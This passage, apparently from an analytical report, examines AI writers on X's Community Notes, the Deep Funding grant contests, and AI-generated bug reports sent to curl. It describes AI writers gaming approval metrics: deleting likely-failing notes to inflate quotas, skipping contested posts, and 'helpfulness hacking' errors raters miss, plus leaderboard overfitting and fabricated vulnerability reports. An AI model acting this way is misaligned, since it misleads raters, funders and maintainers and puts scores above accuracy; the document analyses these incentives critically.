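- At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of helpful notes on a model called ClaimOpinion, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

ClaimOpinion is a small language model that X trained on past notes and ratings. It predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. X also uses the model when developers ask X to evaluate a draft. None of the three checks tests whether a note is true, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note.

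Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had begun this process. Of these, 32 had gone on to publish a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active. The checks stopped only five of the other 33, all on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. There are fewer developers than accounts, because one operator can run several.

After admission, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

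hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

X calculates this over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so a writer isn't penalized for choosing posts that few people see.

Suppose raters find 12 of an account's 100 notes helpful and 2 unhelpful, and the rest stay undecided. The hit rate is (12 − 2)/100, or 10%, and the account may submit 50 notes a day. With 22 helpful and 2 unhelpful, the hit rate is 20% and the account may submit 500 a day, the maximum. If both accounts use their full quotas and keep the same share of helpful notes, the first gets 6 notes a day onto X and the second gets 110, about 18 times as many, though its share of helpful notes is less than twice as high.

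Most human volunteers would do badly under this rule. Among human notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and a quota of about five notes a day. X also limits an AI writer to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts were unhelpful, and to two a day if eight of its last ten were. X therefore rations raters' attention according to each writer's past record, whereas an advertising auction would charge for it.

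The formula gives writers a reason to skip some posts. A new note raises a writer's expected hit rate only if its chance of a helpful verdict, minus its chance of an unhelpful one, is higher than the current hit rate. For example, if a writer has a hit rate of 15% and a note on a contested post has a 12% chance of a helpful verdict and a 2% chance of an unhelpful one, writing that note lowers the expected hit rate, however accurate the note is.

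Volunteers can write notes on any post, but AI writers must choose from candidates that X supplies. These come in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signaled that a post is misleading.

| Feed | Posts per day | How a post qualifies | Median age of posts | Coverage of posts with a helpful human note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 428 | Several requests for a note, strongest demand | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
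| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | An indirect sign, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

A newcomer gets only the Small feed. The next two feeds require 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and an unhelpful rate of at most 10%. For the XXL feed, a writer also needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the last 90 days. These conditions keep weak writers away from posts that mostly don't need a note, but they also favor established writers. Half the posts a newcomer sees are more than ten hours old, while an established writer sees many within three hours of posting. Early notes collect more of the ratings that a note needs to win approval.

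### The platform's own entrant

SpaceXAI, which owns X and organizes the competition, also runs the largest entrant, the Community Writer. The Community Writer uses the same API as the other entrants, and SpaceXAI has published its code. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how it operated from June 2 to June 29, 2026.

Before writing anything, it uses a small neural network to estimate whether a post will ever receive a helpful note, based on the post's text, its views and replies, and its author's history on Community Notes. Only 17.1% of posts in the XXL feed pass this filter, but they include about three quarters of the feed's posts for which a human had written a helpful note.

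Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, then research the post and write up to three drafts each. CN Grok is a version that SpaceXAI trained further on what people had previously found helpful in Community Notes. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. This is the same best-of-N selection that an arena performs, but it happens inside a single entrant and uses predicted approval as the score.

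The surviving drafts go through several filters. One is another Grok model, trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. A second compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake. Both mainly predict how raters will judge the note. A third checks the evidence using screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If the note says a picture is old, for example, the source must contain the same picture.

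During the four weeks, the XXL feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 received a helpful note.

After submission, another model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are likely to fail. It can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and otherwise after five. Deletion saves raters from reading these notes, but it also helps the writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the denominator of the hit rate, but it no longer counts as unhelpful in the numerator. For example, a writer with 12 helpful and 10 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 2%, which allows about six notes a day. If it had deleted the ten unhelpful notes before the verdict, its hit rate would be 12% and its quota would be 110. Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as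 low quality in their own comparisons to avoid this distortion.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted.

The comparison with other AI writers is less informative because they worked mostly from the smaller feeds, and Miller and colleagues didn't adjust for that or for how much each developer spent. Among notes with enough ratings, the Community Writer had a higher success rate than the other AI writers combined (p = 0.037).

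Arena earns money from companies it ranks, whereas X's owner competes in its own arena. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer gets no private data feed and has the same quotas as other AI writers. But the company that operates it also writes the admission rules, the quota formula and the scoring algorithm. That company has a technical advantage too, because X's terms forbid developers to train a foundation model on content from X, so outsiders may not build an equivalent of CN Grok without permission.

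The Community Writer submitted notes on more than 1,300 posts a day, while one account may submit at most 500 notes a day. If the quota applies to each account separately, the operator must have used at least three accounts. Miller and colleagues confirm that it uses several, though they say this is for testing new features. Any developer with a good record could presumably do the same, which makes the quota less effective at preventing one developer from dominating.

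### Saved ratings and skipped posts

The Community Writer saves raters' time. It produced 52% of the helpful notes with 22% of the ratings, so all other writers combined needed nearly four times as many ratings per helpful note. Part of that gap arises because deleted notes stop collecting ratings. A few of those notes would presumably have won approval eventually.

But a writer can also save ratings by avoiding contested posts, which use up many ratings without producing a verdict. Purnell describes notes that have dozens of ratings, most of them positive, but still can't appear because the support comes from one side. A model that learns which posts end in a helpful note will avoid posts like that. The deletion model can have a similar effect. It receives the early ratings broken down by the raters' viewpoint, so it can withdraw a note as soon as the two sides disagree, before later ratings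 have a chance to show agreement between them.

Some evidence suggests that AI writers haven't abandoned contested subjects. In Purnell's data, which run to March 2026, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Both AI rates are below the 18.0% for AI notes overall, so an AI writer would still have a better chance of a larger quota if it dropped these subjects.

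The bridging algorithm already keeps many such notes off the site. The research organization ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. A writer loses little by skipping a post if its note would never have appeared. But skipping posts also means losing the occasional note that raters on both sides would have approved, and a writer can't find out which posts those are without trying.

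So the same steps probably save time and also steer writers away from contested posts, but nobody has measured the second effect. Miller and colleagues report how many posts each filter removes from each feed, but they don't break the numbers down by topic. Comparing the topics of rejected and accepted posts with similar numbers of views would largely settle the question.

### A field test on the same posts

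Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, entered their own AI writer and studied how raters received it. The writer used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It didn't see any existing notes on the post. From November 2025 to January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

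Raters liked the AI notes better than the human ones, but this advantage came almost entirely from raters in the political center and on the left. Li and Bakker sorted raters into three political groups. On the scale from 0 to 1, raters in the center gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The AI advantage was also about 0.10 on the left, but only about 0.01 on the right.

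Yet only 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, against 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Volunteers can write about a post as soon as they see it, but an AI writer has to wait until users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. According to Li and Bakker, the penalty in the bridging algorithm then pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, because there isn't enough data to outweigh it. (Selvam and colleagues write the penalty in a form that grows with the number of ratings, which would not have this effect, so the strength of the pull in X's live system is unclear.)

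Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, to take timing out of the comparison. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Slightly more AI notes passed the threshold, 2.40% against 1.89%, but that difference could be due to chance. These results support the timing explanation but don't fully prove it, because so few notes pass with so few ratings. Raters' preference for the AI notes was also mild. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the pairs were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest.

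Much of the AI advantage in Purnell's data may come from the feeds, which give AI writers posts that many users already want corrected. In that data, 18.0% of AI notes were helpful, against 8.9% of human notes, but the AI and human notes were on different posts. On the posts that reached Li and Bakker's writer, human notes succeeded 18.02% of the time, about twice the usual human rate.

Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and these suggest what the AI notes did well. More raters praised the sources in AI notes than in human ones (58.2% against 51.2%), and fewer called the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The complaint that most distinguished AI notes from human ones was that the note wasn't needed. Raters gave this reason in an average of 36.6% of "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human ones. Often the AI had corrected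 a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. Nathan Young's team had the same problem with its first version and added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric, according to Purnell.

### Whether approved notes are accurate

All these results measure approval. To find out whether the approved AI notes are true, experts would have to check a random sample, ideally alongside approved human notes on the same posts. The available evidence on the AI notes' accuracy is less direct.

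Experts checked 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. Miller and colleagues cite the study's finding that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, long before X admitted AI writers. A person who writes a few notes by hand has little reason to optimize for the scoring rule, so accuracy and approval may have been more closely correlated then than they are now.

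Li and Bakker compared the factual reliability of the websites that notes cite. On a scale from 0 to 5, the sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. Their AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, and volunteers did so in 1.6%. However, the service that rated the websites covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the volunteers'. A note can also misreport a reliable source.

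Raters who were unhappy with a note marked it as incorrect about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). If raters can spot errors, AI notes are about as accurate as human ones overall. But this comparison can't rule out helpfulness hacking, which would consist of errors that raters miss.

Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes mistakes by AI writers. In October 2025, one proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. The AI account later corrected itself. Another note called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and raters kept it off the site too. Raters evidently catch errors that an ordinary reader can recognize. But the protest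 video shows that a rejected note can still do harm, because contributors can see and copy it while the rating is under way.

### Notes that raters help to revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let raters influence what a note says as well as judge it. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions up to May 5, 2026, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

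The most common suggestions disputed a claim (40.1%) or argued about whether the post needed a note (21.4%). Grok was most likely to act on criticism of sources (37.7% of cases) and editing advice (31.3%). It rarely acted on statements of personal values (1.2%) or objections to the use of AI (4%).

Later versions scored higher than first drafts on the bridging algorithm. De and colleagues credit the feedback, and the gains were larger when Grok had adopted a suggestion that disputed a claim. Some of the improvement may be a statistical artifact, however. X is more likely to replace a note when its ratings are poor, and a note whose score was low by chance will tend to score higher next time even if it doesn't change. De and colleagues also compare the first version with the best one, which inflates the gain because the best version is chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores.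 Comparing the first version with the last is more convincing, and the last also scored higher.

Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, while an ordinary AI note attracted 12 and a human note 23. Revising a note makes the shortage worse, because each new version starts with no ratings and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. The posts that received collaborative notes may also be harder cases, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

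### Coordinated rating

An entrant could also use friendly raters to win approval, which counts as collusion in the selection model. The bridging algorithm makes this harder than in an ordinary vote, because support from a block of like-minded accounts mostly increases a note's slant. Selvam and colleagues studied accounts that only pretend to disagree. A coordinated group could build rating histories that place its members on different sides and then support the same note, so that the algorithm treats their support as a broad consensus.

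In a simulation on X's published data up to January 2025, up to 10.7% of notes with at least 10 ratings and a below-median score could have passed the threshold with fewer than 10 coordinated ratings. As with vote rigging on Chatbot Arena, a few well-placed ratings can affect a result more than many ordinary ones.

X has responded with a safeguard called population sample filtering. Contributors rate some notes because they went looking for them and others because X asked them to. X now calculates a second score from the ratings it requested, and if the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they would need many more accounts, about a hundred times as many if X asked 1% of contributors about each note.

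The 10.7% figure applies only to the core formula. The simulation left out other defenses that X uses, such as detecting accounts that keep rating the same notes and recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also ends when the note passes, whereas a real note attracts new ratings once it is visible, and a bad one may soon disappear again. On the other hand, the researchers used an approximate method to choose the ratings, and a better method might need fewer. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X's owner and a fifth was an intern there, so they know the system well and have an interest in showing that it is now safe.

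Truong and colleagues, who are independent of X, studied the opposite attack, in which dishonest raters keep good notes from appearing. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down every note they recognized as helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes. A filter is supposed to exclude raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but beyond that point the dishonest raters had shifted the verdicts themselves.

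Raters who targeted only one side's notes could suppress all of them once they made up about 20% of raters, and they hardly affected the other side's notes. In a polarized population whose members mostly rated notes from one camp, around 5% was enough to suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes. In most simulated conditions with honest raters, more than 40% of helpful notes still never appeared.

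These percentages depend on simulated people whose political views vary along a single dimension, and the study covers the basic algorithm without most of X's later safeguards. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, though fewer would be enough if many honest raters are inactive. Suppressing a whole class of notes would therefore take a large group of raters, whereas Selvam and colleagues' attack on the unprotected formula could promote a single note with a handful of accounts. Neither study measured how often anyone has tried these attacks on the live site.

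## Deep Funding, where models compete to match a small jury

Deep Funding is a series of contests for dividing grant money among the open-source software projects that support Ethereum. Entrants submit lists that give every project a share of the money, usually with the help of AI, and a small jury of experts compares some of the projects. The jurors never see the lists, so presentation doesn't affect their judgments, whereas a smooth answer can win over voters on Chatbot Arena and raters on Community Notes. But a list can still score well by reproducing the jurors' habits and mistakes.

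### Buterin's proposal

Buterin described the mechanism in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a February 2025 essay on his website. He started from the familiar problem that most voters have little time for any one decision, so they don't vote or they copy somebody influential. A single AI could decide for them, but that would give a lot of power to whoever controls it.

Buterin wanted a simple, fixed mechanism to serve as the rules of a game, with competing AIs as the players. The rules can be simple because checking an answer is easier than producing it. An expert who couldn't rank thousands of software libraries can still compare two. Nobody has to trust or understand the AIs, because any that don't match the jury's judgments score poorly.

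He called one version "distilled human judgment". The organizer has a very long list of questions, perhaps a million, and a jury that carefully answers only about 100 of them. Anyone may submit answers to the whole list, using any method. The organizer then adopts the combination of submissions that best fits the jury's answers. Entrants don't know which questions the jury will get, so they have to take all of them seriously.

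The mechanism works only if models that match the jurors on the sample also do well on the remaining questions. A model should do so if it matches the jurors by assessing what the projects do, but it can also match them by copying their preference for famous names, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How a list earns its reward

Jurors see two projects, A and B, and say how many times more credit one deserves than the other. If a juror says that B deserves r times as much as A, a list that gives them shares x_A and x_B receives the penalty

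(ln(x_B / x_A) − ln r)²

The penalties add up over all the jury's answers, and the lowest total is best. Suppose a juror says that B deserves 3 times as much as A, and two entrants have submitted lists:

| List | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.164 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.261 |
| Equal blend | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 |

Because of the logarithms, a ratio that is twice too high costs as much as one that is twice too low.

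Buterin suggested finding the weighted average of all lists that best fits the jury, and splitting the reward according to the weights. Here the best average weights the two lists equally, so each entrant gets half the money. List 1 was closer to the juror but earns no more than list 2, because the reward depends on how much each list contributes to the average.

This protects the mechanism against exact clones. If the first entrant submits list 1 twice, no new blends become possible, so the two copies together still get a weight of one half and the entrant gets half the money.

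Buterin also wanted the rule to resist slightly modified copies, but such copies can profit from noise in the jury's answers. Suppose an honest entrant gives the correct ratio, 3, and a rival submits two less accurate copies of that list, one with a ratio of 2.5 and the other with 3.6. If the juror answers below 2.5 or above 3.6, one of the copies fits better than any blend and takes the whole reward. If the logarithm of a juror's answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 around the truth, answers are typically off by a factor of about 1.65, and the rival takes everything 72% of the time. With ratios of 2.9 and 3.1, the rival would do so 95% of the time.

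To do this, the rival has to know or guess the honest list. That is hard if lists stay secret until the deadline, but many entrants in the 2026 contest started from the same published baseline. An entrant gains less by submitting near-copies of its own list, because most of what the copies win comes out of the original's share.

Buterin also worried that people would flood a project with code that looks impressive but does nothing. A jury would recognize such code, but an AI might not, and the AI's developer has little reason to improve it if the jury answers only 100 questions in a million. He therefore proposed letting anyone flag a suspicious contribution, which the jury must then judge. The flagger earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. If the reward and penalty are the same size, flagging is profitable on average whenever the jury is more likely than not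 to agree. The main benefit is indirect: AI developers have a reason to make their models recognize useless contributions, because they know these are likely to end up in the jury's sample.

### The contests of 2025

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, ran a related contest in spring 2025. Entrants had 36 hours to predict how a grant round would divide $1.5 million and were scored against the actual allocations. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models competed for $10,000. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing, an 84% reduction in squared error.

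The useful predictors included the number of past donors, the amount each had given, and online enthusiasm for the project. These predict donors' behavior well, but they measure popularity more than value. Mehta, who also helped organize Deep Funding, proposed using such models to detect manipulated rounds or even to replace their results. A reader replied on the forum that they had seen no demand for simulated rounds, and that the real test was whether anybody would pay for them.

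In the main contest of 2025, entrants had to predict how jurors would compare 45 software repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. The contest's forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, offered $30,000 for models and another $20,000 for improvements to the contest. The organizers' later status update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counts 30 entries and says the winning model's list was used to distribute funds.

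This contest left out Buterin's blending rule. Prizes went to the top of a leaderboard, and the best single list set the shares, so a developer could gain by submitting several models and hoping one scored well by luck. This is the problem described earlier of selecting among noisy scores.

The entries suggest that contestants could predict the jurors' answers without knowing much about software. One entrant, duemelin, ignored all outside information and used the contest's own formula to fit one number per repository to 374 jury answers. The largest shares went to the archive of proposals for changing Ethereum (EIPs), the most widely used program for running the network (go-ethereum), and its main programming language (Solidity). These are sensible choices, so the jury's answers contain information about value. But the method can only reproduce what the jurors said, and it can't score a repository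 they never compared.

More elaborate models often fitted noise in the data. A participant called kwachunling built a neural network that treated repositories as points in a network of comparisons. It reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but earned nothing on the final one, which kwachunling blamed on overfitting. A team from Bhutan joined with five hours left and briefly took first place with a simple baseline, because the team had also fitted it to the answers used for the provisional ranking. The team was surprised that nobody else seemed to have tried this. It also complained that the organizers had broken a promise to divide each juror's answers evenly among the training and test sets.

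A committee gave $2,000 to each of the five most insightful write-ups, regardless of score. One prize went to a group that had experimented with dummy accounts and admitted to overfitting on the leaderboard. Committee members disagreed about the contest's purpose. One said Allan Niemerg was gaming the system by building a simulated persona for each juror, because the goal was to calculate what repositories deserve. Another criticized a different entrant for trying to do better than the jurors when the purpose was to mimic them. The scoring formula supports the second view, since it rewards only agreement with the jury.

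### How much the jury's answers can settle

Niemerg later took over collecting the jury data. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) reports that the first phase produced about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in nine months. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. In the median answer, one project deserved 5 times as much as the other, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the list that best reconciled all the answers.

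Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerate differences by a factor of about three. But disagreement alone could explain most of that factor, even if jurors meant what they said. If two jurors disagree 40% of the time, then on a typical pair about 72% of jurors prefer one project and 28% the other. If each juror says "5 times" in favor of the project they prefer, the opposite answers partly cancel, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a ratio of 2.05, close to the 1.8 in the data.

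Better instructions could reduce exaggeration by jurors, and better information could help those who don't know the projects. Neither would remove honest disagreement about what Ethereum needs most, and when jurors disagree in this way, the average is a compromise that few of them would defend.

The data also leave a lot of uncertainty about each project. With 45 projects there are 990 possible pairs, so the jury gave less than one answer per pair, and each project appeared in about 29 comparisons. duemelin's list had a mean squared error of 4.22 on the answers it was fitted to. The square root is 2.05, which corresponds to missing by a factor of nearly 8, though a few extreme answers inflate this number and most misses were smaller. If the errors are independent, 29 comparisons determine a project's share only to within a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. A project that appears to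 deserve $10,000 might deserve anything from $4,700 to $21,000.

Choosing the best model is also difficult. The organizers have published 628 answers from the trial and kept 221 of them for the final ranking. Suppose one model gives exactly the ratios that a very large jury would give, and another is typically off by 20%. With this much noise, the worse model would win about one time in four.

One extreme answer can shift a lot of funding. A juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in Solidity. According to Niemerg, once this was reconciled with the other answers, Solidity received about 25% of all the funding. The juror may not have intended that, but the interface didn't show the consequences. If a list puts the ratio at 5, this answer adds 28 to the list's penalty, as much as 58 answers that the list misses by a factor of two.

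For the later prediction market, the organizers replaced squared errors with the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less steeply. This limits the effect of an answer like 999 but doesn't settle who should decide on the formula. *Deep Funding*, a set of notes by Gasquez, who won the spring 2025 contest, argues that the choice of formula has a very large effect on how the money is divided. In the pilot with the Huber loss, the EIPs repository received 30%, which jurors didn't find reasonable. duemelin's fit with squared errors, which used only part of the data, gave it 17%.

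Gasquez also makes a more basic objection, that nobody has defined what would count as success. No process evaluates the shares once they are set. If the organizers already have enough comparisons to rank every project, they could use those directly and skip the models. Answering this objection would require an independent test, such as asking a new and larger jury which of two complete lists it prefers. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, an essay on comparing such mechanisms, similarly suggests using jurors' pairwise choices to decide between competing lists.

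### From a leaderboard to a market

The organizers began moving to prediction markets while the 2025 contest was still running. *Deep Funding*, the proposal for the new design by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, gave several reasons. Developers would no longer benefit from submitting many models, because profit would depend on the money behind a prediction. They could also specialize in the projects they knew instead of estimating every share. And a market could run repeatedly with less manual work.

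In this market, a trader can exchange one dollar for a full set of tokens, one per project. After the jury decides, each token pays its project's share of the dollar, based on the jury's answers. A token for a project with a 5% share pays 5 cents, so a trader who expects that share would buy it at 3 cents. Before the jury decides, each token's price serves as an estimate of its project's share. Jurors need to check only some of the markets, especially those with volatile or suspicious prices. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can pay for a jury evaluation, an option that resembles Buterin's challenge rule.

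Yeung and colleagues also argue that a market can correct the jury's biases if the jurors' identities stay hidden. Traders who know that jurors favor a certain kind of project will include that bias in the price, but traders who don't know who the jurors are can only estimate what each project deserves.

But even with names hidden, traders can learn a bias that most experts share, because the organizers have published hundreds of earlier answers. Entrants in 2026 did this. Gasquez trained a model of jurors' preferences on public comparisons, then applied it to projects the jurors hadn't compared. Another write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the forum thread for that year's contest, describes using the earlier jury's votes as a practice test and reducing the average ranking error from 11.1 places to 7.2. These are sensible ways to predict a jury, but they carry the old jury's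 biases forward.

In the trial market, which used the 2025 data, traders put up more than $10,000. Of ten model developers who received a subsidy, five made a profit and three had a small loss. These results, which the organizers call good news, show that some traders beat the prices they found, but not that the final prices were accurate. The trial needed about $44,000 to keep trading possible, of which $38,000 came back. The organizers treat the lost $6,000 as the cost of information, assuming that the prices ended closer to the jury's views than they began.

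They also acknowledge an unsolved problem with the amount of money in the market. Prices barely move if there is too much and swing wildly if there is too little, so a technical setting affects how much each project receives.

The next round, GG24, was to divide $350,000 according to market prices. The organizers argue in a status update that a project that buys its own tokens to raise its share just loses money to better-informed traders. Gasquez warns, however, that a project may find it worthwhile to push up its own price at the last minute.

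A rough calculation supports the warning. Suppose a project deserves 2% of the funding, and its supporters buy its tokens until the price rises from 2 cents to 3. They pay 2.5 cents on average for tokens worth 2 cents, losing half a cent on each. But the extra percentage point of funding earns the project $3,500, so the scheme is profitable unless moving the price that far takes more than 700,000 tokens, or $17,500. At the time of the status update, trades in the round totaled $1,500. Other traders could make the scheme more expensive by selling the project's tokens, but only if enough of them have money in the market and notice in time.

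As a safeguard, evaluators' judgment could override the market if Gitcoin suspected manipulation or if prices were very volatile. That would stop a crude attack, but it also gives people discretion when the most money is at stake, so the mechanism is no longer the simple, fixed set of rules that Buterin described.

The organizers gained further discretion when they opened the jury to almost anyone with an Ethereum name, because a committee of three now decides which judgments count. The committee accepts only judgments with strong written reasons, so persuasive writing can affect the result after all. Two of its first members came from the Dev Tools Guild, whose own projects had been part of the trial and carried over into the round. The organizers called the committee a stopgap and asked for advice on its design.

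### Few jurors and many AI suggestions

Few people wanted to serve on the jury, even though it was open to the public. Niemerg built a new application called Verdict and launched it in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. About 50 people logged in, and roughly 20 finished the task. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best data came from sessions where an organizer sat down with a developer. Niemerg concludes that motivation limits the supply of judgments more than the software does.

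He recommends that no project receive money until someone associated with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but it would also turn competitors into judges, who could rate their rivals low or collude by trading favors.

To make the work easier, Verdict shows jurors AI-written project summaries, which they liked more than any other feature. It also shows which project an AI model would choose and by what ratio. Niemerg based these suggestions on a list by Gasquez and instructed the model to depart from it less than 10% of the time. Gasquez also competed in the 2026 contest, so jurors saw advice derived from a contestant's work. Nothing suggests that he sought an advantage, but a list close to his would benefit if jurors followed the advice.

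The contest had three levels, and its thread offered $10,000 for write-ups. On the first level, entrants estimated the shares of 98 projects. One entrant, collinsaondongu, kept making the shares more unequal because each step improved the score, until Solidity had about 37% of the total. The entrant took this as proof that the jury rated Solidity far above the other projects. The result could also reflect a few extreme answers, like the earlier 999.

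Some first-level entrants learned what the jury valued. One of them, Anas, tested whether jurors favored software that many other projects depend on, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.13). With fewer than 100 projects, that could easily be chance, but it rules out a strong positive link. The jury gave high shares to specifications and to programs that run the network, though little other software depends on them.

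The second level concerned originality, meaning how much of the credit a project should keep rather than pass on to the software it builds on. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant describes 22 versions of a model that sorted projects into categories. By adjusting the categories after each score, the entrant reduced the error from 0.2191 to 0.1521. Some of this improvement is probably real, since compilers contain more original work than configuration files. But when models are tested repeatedly against the same answers, adjustments that happen to fit noise in those answers also lower the error.

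On the third level, entrants divided the credit for 83 projects among 3,677 dependencies, the pieces of outside software those projects use. The public leaderboard scored only three of the 83, and the organizers released the answers for those three about a week before the deadline. Anas copied them and got an error of about 0.00000000016, due to rounding. Ash had made more than 50 submissions, with errors that stayed near 0.27. After the release, he built a general model that scored 0.36, then used what he had learned from the answers to write prompts for a language model, which lowered the error to 0.0753. The lowest public score therefore came from copying and didn't measure accuracy on the other 80 projects, which only a hidden set of answers could test.

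The third-level answers also depended heavily on AI. Verdict gave developers an AI-generated list of shares to correct, and they typically changed four to seven of them. Anas recognized that most of the AI's numbers would stay unchanged, so he used the list as his main source. In another submission, a dependency's rank on the AI's list accounted for 60% of the total importance of the model's inputs, and its creator called the result essentially "a rank-calibrator".

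Niemerg reports that several developers thought the AI had correctly identified the most important dependencies. But they had seen its answers before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely whether or not the AI is right. Showing the suggestions to only a random half of the jurors would reveal how much of the agreement comes from seeing them.

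## Volunteer reviewers of code, bug reports and papers

Deep Funding's organizers struggled to recruit jurors. Open source projects and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, already have people who judge submissions from strangers, and most of them are volunteers. These places have all the parts of an open submission arena, though nobody designed them for AI entrants. On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge or close.

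A project can merge any number of good changes, so entrants compete only for the maintainers' time. Maintainers can also run the code, which makes it harder to win approval with a smooth presentation than on Chatbot Arena, but this checking takes up a volunteer's time.

### How bad submissions crowd out good ones

Suppose reviewers handle 20 submissions a day and pick them at random. If 10 good and 10 bad ones arrive, the reviewers find all 10 good ones. If 10 good and 90 bad ones arrive, they get through a fifth of the pile and find about 2. With G good submissions, B bad ones and time for only K of them, the expected number of good ones found is

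K × G / (G + B).

If reviewers instead keep all submissions and review them in order, the queue grows by 80 a day. After ten days, a new submission waits 40 days for review.

Reviewers can do better by glancing at each submission first. Suppose 90% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones survive the glance. That leaves 27 submissions, 9 of them good, and the reviewers find 6.7 of the good ones. If AI polishes the bad submissions so that half of them survive, 54 are left and the reviewers find only 3.3 good ones. Polishing bad submissions therefore does harm even if the reviewers never accept one.

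Good submissions can also crowd each other out. Suppose 100 accurate bug reports arrive in a day and only one describes a serious flaw. If the reviewers have time to read 20 of them, picked at random, they have a 20% chance of reading the serious one that day.

### curl's bug bounty and the reports that followed

The software project curl, whose program transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, has dealt with both kinds of crowding within a year. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the seven maintainers on its security team were receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025, and that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days.

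At the time, curl paid a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). People began sending in reports that AI had made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. A bounty encourages such reports because they take almost no effort to generate. If each report takes a dollar's worth of effort and the reward is $500, sending them is profitable on average even if only 1 in 400 succeeds.

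The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to GitHub, but returned on March 1 because GitHub's tools didn't suit the team. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports dropped substantially in February, perhaps partly because of the move.

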